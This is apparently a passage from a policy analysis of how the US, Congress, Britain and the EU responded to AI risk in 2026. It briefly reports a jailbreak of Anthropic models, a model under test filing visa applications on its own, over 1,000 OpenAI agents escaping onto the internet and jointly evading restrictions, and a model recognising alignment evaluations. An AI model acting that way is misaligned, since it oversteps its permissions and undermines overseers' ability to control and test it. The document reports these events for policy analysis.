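On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on Trump's instructions, phoned Amodei to say that a letter was coming. It barred anyone who was not a US national, including foreign employees of American companies, from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Amodei called back that night after realising that Anthropic would have to take the models offline entirely, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Axios' account of these calls comes mostly from one unnamed US official, who had reason to make the government look decisive. The date and effect of the directive are better supported, because Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives both without relying on the calls.

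The trigger was a warning from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic. Amazon had found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the problem to Bessent, according to another unnamed source. The US official told Axios that the government then ran its own tests. Cybersecurity experts later wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness.

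Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. CAISI and the NSA rejected the engineers' first changes and asked for more, the same official said. On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, subject to negotiated conditions, as GARP reports. Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

The administration disclaimed licensing on 2 June, but by the end of the month it was deciding when Anthropic could put its models back on sale. Sacks had predicted something like this, but not that it would happen through export controls. Lutnick used that power, which the government would have had even if Trump had never signed the order.

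Influence had shifted since May from Sacks and his ally Sriram Krishnan to Bessent and Lutnick. Bessent and Lutnick stood beside Trump at the G7 summit in mid-June, while Sacks had stepped back from daily involvement and Krishnan was about to leave the White House. When the White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, Sacks objected on X: "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." OpenAI released the model in stages despite his objection.

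### Trump's attack and the accord

Over the weekend of 12 September, Amodei called for the AI race to slow down to avoid a catastrophe. Trump replied in three posts on Monday 14 September. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes the posts. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and added: "We already have tremendous criminal and regulatory powers over these companies!" He also took credit for stopping Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'".

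Trump was rejecting new restrictions while boasting that he had used the existing ones, though *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that his officials had been meeting almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails. It is less clear who was influencing him at this point than in May or June.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord was voluntary. Trump called it "almost like a constitution" (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal*). Vance, by contrast, used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’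 executive order and industry accord*).

The accord is less of a reversal than it looks, because a president who thinks existing powers are enough can sign a voluntary agreement without contradicting himself. He didn't soften towards China either. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he refused to work with Beijing on the issue at about the same time. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, which would be a much bigger change.

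In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

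The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when an unnamed official gave Semafor the dates and the White House confirmed them in a public statement that evening. The dates appear in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
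| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadlines by signing a contract and publishing a plan, without making any model safer. Still, the commitments are a change for an administration that was removing safety requirements in early 2025. Kratsios, who had complained about an atmosphere of fear, attended the meeting that set the deadlines.

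### How process tracing works

Historians and political scientists use process tracing to explain a single case, where they can't run an experiment or compare averages. They list rival explanations, work out what evidence each would have left, such as a phone call or a clause in a draft, and look for that evidence in the order and details of events.

Some traces should almost always be present if an explanation is true. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town that night. Being in town proves little, but being elsewhere nearly clears the suspect. Investigators call this a hoop test because an explanation has to get through it, like a hoop, to remain plausible. By contrast, finding a smoking gun in the suspect's hand is close to proof, but not finding one means little because most murderers would have thrown it away.

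Both tests are applications of Bayes' rule. The probabilities below are invented, and the explanation starts at 30%.

| Test | Chance of the trace if the explanation is right | Chance if it is wrong | Estimate if the trace is found | Estimate if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

Readers can use the same arithmetic to decide how far to discount anonymous sources. If there is a 10% chance that an unnamed official would describe a smoking gun that didn't exist, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 2.4, and the estimate rises only to about 50%.

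### Five explanations for the White House's moves

An explanation of the White House's behaviour has to pass these tests separately for each step, because what caused one decision may not have influenced the next. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each of five explanations fits.

| Step | New evidence of capability | Public opinion | Industry lobbying | Changes of staff | Quarrel with Anthropic |
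|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards reviews, April and May | Well | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Poorly |
| Cancelled order, 21 May | Poorly | Poorly | Well | Poorly | Poorly |
| Signed order, 2 June | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Poorly |
| Export controls, 12 June | Partly | Poorly | Poorly | Partly | Partly |
| End of the controls, 30 June | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |
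| Trump's posts, 14 September | Poorly | Poorly | Partly | Poorly | Partly |
| Accord and its deadlines | Partly | Partly | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |

**New evidence of capability** passes its hoop test for the spring change because the evidence came before the change. The administration published a light-touch framework on 20 March, Anthropic announced Mythos 18 days later, and within another month officials were planning reviews. Hassett also said on the record that Mythos was the reason. But an unnamed source quoted in Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* said that a plan for the Pentagon to test AI was in the works before Mythos. That plan covered AI used by federal, state and local governments, so it doesn't show that officials were already planning to review every advanced model. Mythos probably sped up some existing work and prompted the rest.

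The models' capabilities can't explain the cancellation on 21 May, because nothing reassuring had happened since April and GPT-5.5 had shown that Mythos was not a one-off. They only partly explain the June controls, because the experts' open letter implies that Lutnick could have sent similar letters to other companies. They do help explain why the controls ended, if CAISI and the NSA really did insist on repairs first. The break-ins by AI models over the summer could also have pushed officials towards the accord, though they didn't stop Trump from dismissing the warnings in September.

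Public opinion favoured oversight throughout, so it is a poor explanation for the policy's repeated changes. In the week Trump cancelled the order, more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, wrote to him to ask for compulsory testing. A poll released the day after the cancellation found that 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, commissioned the poll, but Kahn notes that others also found widespread worry. Trump cancelled the order despite this support for oversight, and he attacked the critics seven weeks before the midterm elections.

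The accord fits an electoral motive better. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that Trump's approval was at record lows and that 74% of Americans lacked trust in AI executives. A signing ceremony was an easy way to respond to that distrust. But the administration also set deadlines a month after the November elections, when it could have let the accord fade if votes had been its only motive. This is modest evidence that officials had other reasons too.

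The events of 21 May are close to conclusive evidence that **industry lobbying** influenced the White House. Sacks phoned Trump, who then cancelled and gave reporters the argument about China that Sacks had been making for more than a year. The accounts of the call are second-hand, but Trump's words and the timing are on the record. The order he signed in June also looks like a response to Sacks, because it has a shorter wait and a clause against licensing. An earlier draft would show whether that clause was new.

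Lobbying doesn't explain why Trump signed anything. The industry also didn't lobby as one group. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the vetting system, and Amazon's warning led to the June controls. Sacks, investors and allied governments had reasons to want those controls lifted, but no call or meeting like the one on 21 May is known to have ended them. The accord leaves companies largely to police themselves, as lobbyists would want, but the administration had preferred voluntary measures since its first weeks, so the accord's reliance on self-policing fits almost any explanation.

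**Staff changes** mattered mostly because they determined whose worries reached Trump. Sacks gave up his post shortly before the Mythos announcement, and Bessent and Wiles might have had more trouble getting their worries to Trump if he had still been in charge of AI policy. But Sacks defeated the May order after leaving the job, so access to Trump mattered more than a title. Axios' unnamed sources describe a clash between Bessent and Cairncross over who should lead, which might explain some of the confusion in June but not the decision to act.

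One possible explanation for the White House's changes of position is the administration's **quarrel with Anthropic**, which began before Mythos. Around the start of March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for threats to national security, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. A directive of 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit the government's use of their products. The directive fits this explanation well, and Chatham House notes that some experts read it that way. Trump's decision to single out Amodei in September also fits. Kahn reports that in the spring the government didn't give OpenAI's plans to widen access to GPT-5.5 the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

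The June controls don't appear to have been mainly a punishment for Anthropic. Within two weeks, the White House also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's models returned once the agencies were satisfied with the repairs. But Anthropic got a legal directive, while OpenAI got a request. That difference could reflect a grudge, or only that Anthropic's models were already on sale and OpenAI's was not.

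## Legislators in Washington, and the British and EU governments

In September 2026, members of Congress heard the same warnings about AI, but their conclusions ranged from no new law to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Britain and the European Union had already softened some of their AI policies, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the chance of a catastrophe.

### How Congress took the warnings

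Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after a summer of break-ins by AI models. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The lawmaker still supported a proposed select committee on AI, because their own staff would then not have to learn the subject.

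Several Republicans suspected the companies' motives. Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Rick Scott of Florida suggested in Raw Story's *I'm not buying it* (2026) that big companies ask for regulation to keep competitors out. This is a fair reason to discount what chief executives say, because if a company would gain from alarming Congress whether or not its product was dangerous, it would be about as likely to give the warning either way. But this motive doesn't explain Coxon's resignation or the break-ins.

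House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Someone who convinced Johnson that extinction was a serious possibility would still have to address his concern about China.

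Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, came closest to saying that new evidence had settled a question when they wrote to congressional leaders that the hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do to computer networks (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But the incidents gave them a better argument for a policy they already supported. They were asking for a vote on a bill they had introduced in September 2025, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI.

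### An hour with the experts

On 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on AI a week later. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. In his letter, Sanders cited Coxon's post and the "extraordinary dangers" of AI.

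Tegmark said afterwards that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He may be right, but he campaigns on the issue and was assessing an event at which he was due to speak. No before-and-after estimates from the senators seem to be public, so the briefing is much weaker evidence than even the uncontrolled survey at Harvard. The Senate's main bipartisan talks stalled within two weeks, but that doesn't prove the briefing failed, because a senator can become more worried and still dislike every bill on offer.

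### How Sanders came to propose a ban

Sanders was worried about extinction well before the autumn, and his worry changed less than the policy he proposed. In a February Senate speech, *Artificial Intelligence*, Sanders (2026) called AI an existential threat and said Hinton had told him there was a real chance that humans would lose control.

| 2026 | Proposal | Dangers Sanders stressed |
|---|---|---|
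| February | Stop building AI data centres | Lost jobs, children's wellbeing, environmental damage, loss of control |
| June | Give the public half of the largest AI companies | Lost jobs, privacy, mental health |
| September | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Companies losing control of their systems |

The June reasons come from *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. They fit a bill about ownership, so the shift in emphasis between June and September may partly reflect which bill he was promoting. The shift does not show that he stopped worrying about extinction in June and started again in September.

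Sanders did name a cause for the ban. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites the summer's break-ins, including more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and worked together to evade restrictions. It also criticizes companies for doing little to back up their promises to halt development if they couldn't make it safe. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's warning can't have prompted it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

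Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers more than its title suggests. It defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that human-level AI, and some would say it already exists. Under the bill, developers could go to prison for up to 20 years. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

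Sanders's answer to the argument about China is a treaty. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes him comparing the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. A treaty would lower q, the added danger from rivals. But the bill's pause depends on the new American agency, not on China's consent, so q could stay high until there was a treaty. The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it.

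### Warner, Hickenlooper and the lead over China

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants both AI safety rules and American leadership in AI. In March a statement from his office criticised the White House's plans as short on substance and opposed overriding state AI laws. In July he introduced a broad set of AI bills. His office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026) presented them as a way to ensure that the United States leads the world in developing AI responsibly. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reports that he had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign.

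Ten weeks later he asked the Senate to pass a much stricter bill. The comparison below is based on King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* for July and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) for September.

| | July bill | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees new models early | National Security Agency | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
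| Time before release | At least 21 days | At least 45 days |
| Safety requirements | None after testing | Safety plans and enforceable technical standards |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |

This is a real change in policy position. Between the two bills, Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins and Coxon resigned, so the change is likely connected to those events. On the Senate floor, however, Warner said that if Congress didn't get safety right, it might miss its chance to deal with jobs, liability and national security. That is a reason to put safety first at almost any P(doom).

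Warner kept the same view of China when the bill changed. In a PBS News interview on 15 September (*Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026), he maintained that the United States could have stronger safeguards without losing the race with China.

Whether he is right depends on what the 45 days achieve. A short delay isn't automatically easier to justify than a long one. If 45 days of waiting removes about an eighth as much risk as a year, and costs about an eighth as much, the tipping point in the high-rivalry case stays at 17%. But if testers used the time to find faults, and this removed 10% of the risk, the tipping point would fall to about 6%. An official who puts P(doom) at 10% should then support Warner's 45 days while still opposing a one-year pause. (These are illustrative numbers again, and companies could also give the board access while they finished other work,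 which would lower the cost.)

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat on the Commerce Committee, combined the same two aims two weeks after his re-election in November. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he wants American AI to be the best in the world and thinks it is good that companies are moving fast. But he said, "Maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited," meaning AI that keeps improving itself. He pointed out that the government already regulates nuclear weapons and checks aircraft before they enter service.

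These remarks state a position, but there is no earlier statement here to show whether it changed. They are also less definite than Warner's bill. Aircraft need official approval before they carry passengers, and a similar rule for AI would be far stricter than Warner's July proposal, but Hickenlooper said only that Congress should work out which safeguards are fundamental.

### One objection, and a dispute about the states

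On 29 September, Warner asked for unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Cruz objected. Cruz told the Senate that he shared the concerns about safety and was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader, on his own bill about catastrophic risk. He thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he preferred a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as a race with China.

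Cruz's own talks had already stalled. On 10 September, Gold (2026) expected a bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By the end of the month, both Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). OpenAI had been the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let companies police themselves (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*).

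People who agreed about the danger disagreed about whether federal law should override state law. A House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would require large developers to publish safety frameworks but also override state laws on AI development for three years. In a letter to Senate leaders, a group of advocacy organisations asked for binding federal standards that left states free to go further (ARI, 2026). Two legislators with the same P(doom) and the same opinion of safety tests could therefore vote differently because one trusts California more than Congress to regulate AI.

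Warner vowed to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). His prospects improved in November, when Democrats won control of the Senate. Cruz should therefore lose the committee chair in January. The Senate could then adopt a stricter policy even if no senator has revised their estimate of catastrophic AI risk, though Trump could still veto it.

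Waiting for the new Congress could leave too little time to prepare if AI advances quickly. The day after Cruz's objection, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a subcommittee chaired by Hawley that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. On that forecast, a law passed in mid-2027 to prepare for automated AI research would have about an even chance of coming less than 18 months before it.

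### Britain changes a name

Britain did more than any other government to put catastrophic AI risk on the diplomatic agenda. In a speech in October 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he said people didn't need to lose sleep over it yet and Britain wouldn't rush to regulate. The following week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models.

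Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but then shifted its emphasis to growth. In January 2025 the government published an action plan to spread AI through the economy. In February Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and said the text lacked practical clarity and didn't adequately address national security. Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By June ministers had put off the promised law by at least a year, in favour of a broader bill.

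The explanation that ministers no longer saw loss of control as a serious danger fails a hoop test, because they would probably then have cut the institute's work on it, and they did not. Kyle said that the institute's work wouldn't change, although it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million project to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control. In 2026 the government's scenarios for 2030 still included one in which misaligned systems pose severe risks.

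The institute has also kept studying models that notice they are being tested. "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute would have had little reason to run that test if it had stopped working on loss of control to focus on ordinary cybercrime.

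The renaming looks like a change in emphasis rather than in the estimated risk, although neither Sunak nor Kyle gave a probability to compare. The delay to the law matters more, because it changed what companies have to do. Ministers wanted investment and good relations with Washington, and either aim could have outweighed the risk even if their estimate of it hadn't changed. Britain wasn't copying the American institute's new name, because the Commerce Department didn't drop "safety" from it until four months later.

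### The EU postpones some rules and adds another

The EU went further than Britain or the United States and passed a comprehensive law, the AI Act, in 2024. Its "high-risk" category mostly covers AI that makes or influences important decisions about individuals, for instance in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks. Under an official code of practice, these include loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction.

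The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, changed these parts in different ways. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed duties would have applied.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
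| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systemic risks of the most capable models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Commission changed its position in a few months. In early July 2025, after more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, a Commission spokesperson told reporters there would be no pause and no grace period. In November the Commission proposed a delay. Its main public reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, so firms would have faced legal duties without knowing how to meet them.

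The missing standards explain much of the delay, but probably not all of it. The Commission was also trying to reduce burdens on business after Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology, partly because of its regulations. At the end of November 2026, the EU's envoy for industrial AI gave a similar warning that Europe would fall further behind without immediate action (EUbusiness, "Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy").

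Critics called the plan a gift to large technology companies. In November 2025 more than 120 civil society groups described the Omnibus and the Commission's related proposals on data protection as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. A person rejected for a job by a biased system in 2027 will have less protection than the original law would have given them. But this argument is about discrimination and privacy, and the delay is weak evidence of how EU officials judge the risk of extinction.

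The European Commission's original proposal didn't ban nudification apps, which make fake naked images of real people. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, caused an international outcry by producing large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. The final amendment included a ban on the apps that also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission (December 2026) announced in "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying" that the ban is now in force.

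Politicians could easily support this ban on fake nudes. Real people were already being harmed, and no European government feared that the ban would make it fall behind China. In the small model both q and b are close to zero, so even a little evidence of harm justifies the rule. The high-risk duties, by contrast, would cost thousands of ordinary businesses money, and EU leaders had come to worry more about those costs.

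### Comparing the three

Members of Congress reacted to the same events within weeks, so they provide the cleanest test of whether the same evidence moves people in the same direction. Warner toughened his bill, Sanders moved to backing a ban, and Hawley and Blumenthal pressed harder for a policy they already supported. Johnson didn't change his position. Hardly anyone is on record as becoming less worried because of the break-ins, so people may have agreed that the evidence pointed to more risk but disagreed about how strong it was and what to do. However, politicians who become less worried have little reason to say so during a scare.

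Britain and the EU are a weaker test because Kyle renamed the institute and the Commission proposed its delay in 2025, before anyone had seen Mythos or the summer's break-ins. Those decisions show how governments treated earlier, more ambiguous evidence when growth was their priority. The EU's institutions could have abandoned the delay in 2026 as evidence of danger accumulated, but that evidence was about the most capable models, and the Omnibus had left the rules for those models in place.

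Whether a government is tightening or loosening its rules is also a poor guide to how strict it is. The EU loosened its law in 2026 but still has binding safety duties for developers of the most capable models. Washington tightened its policy over the same months, but by December its main safety agreement with those developers was still voluntary.
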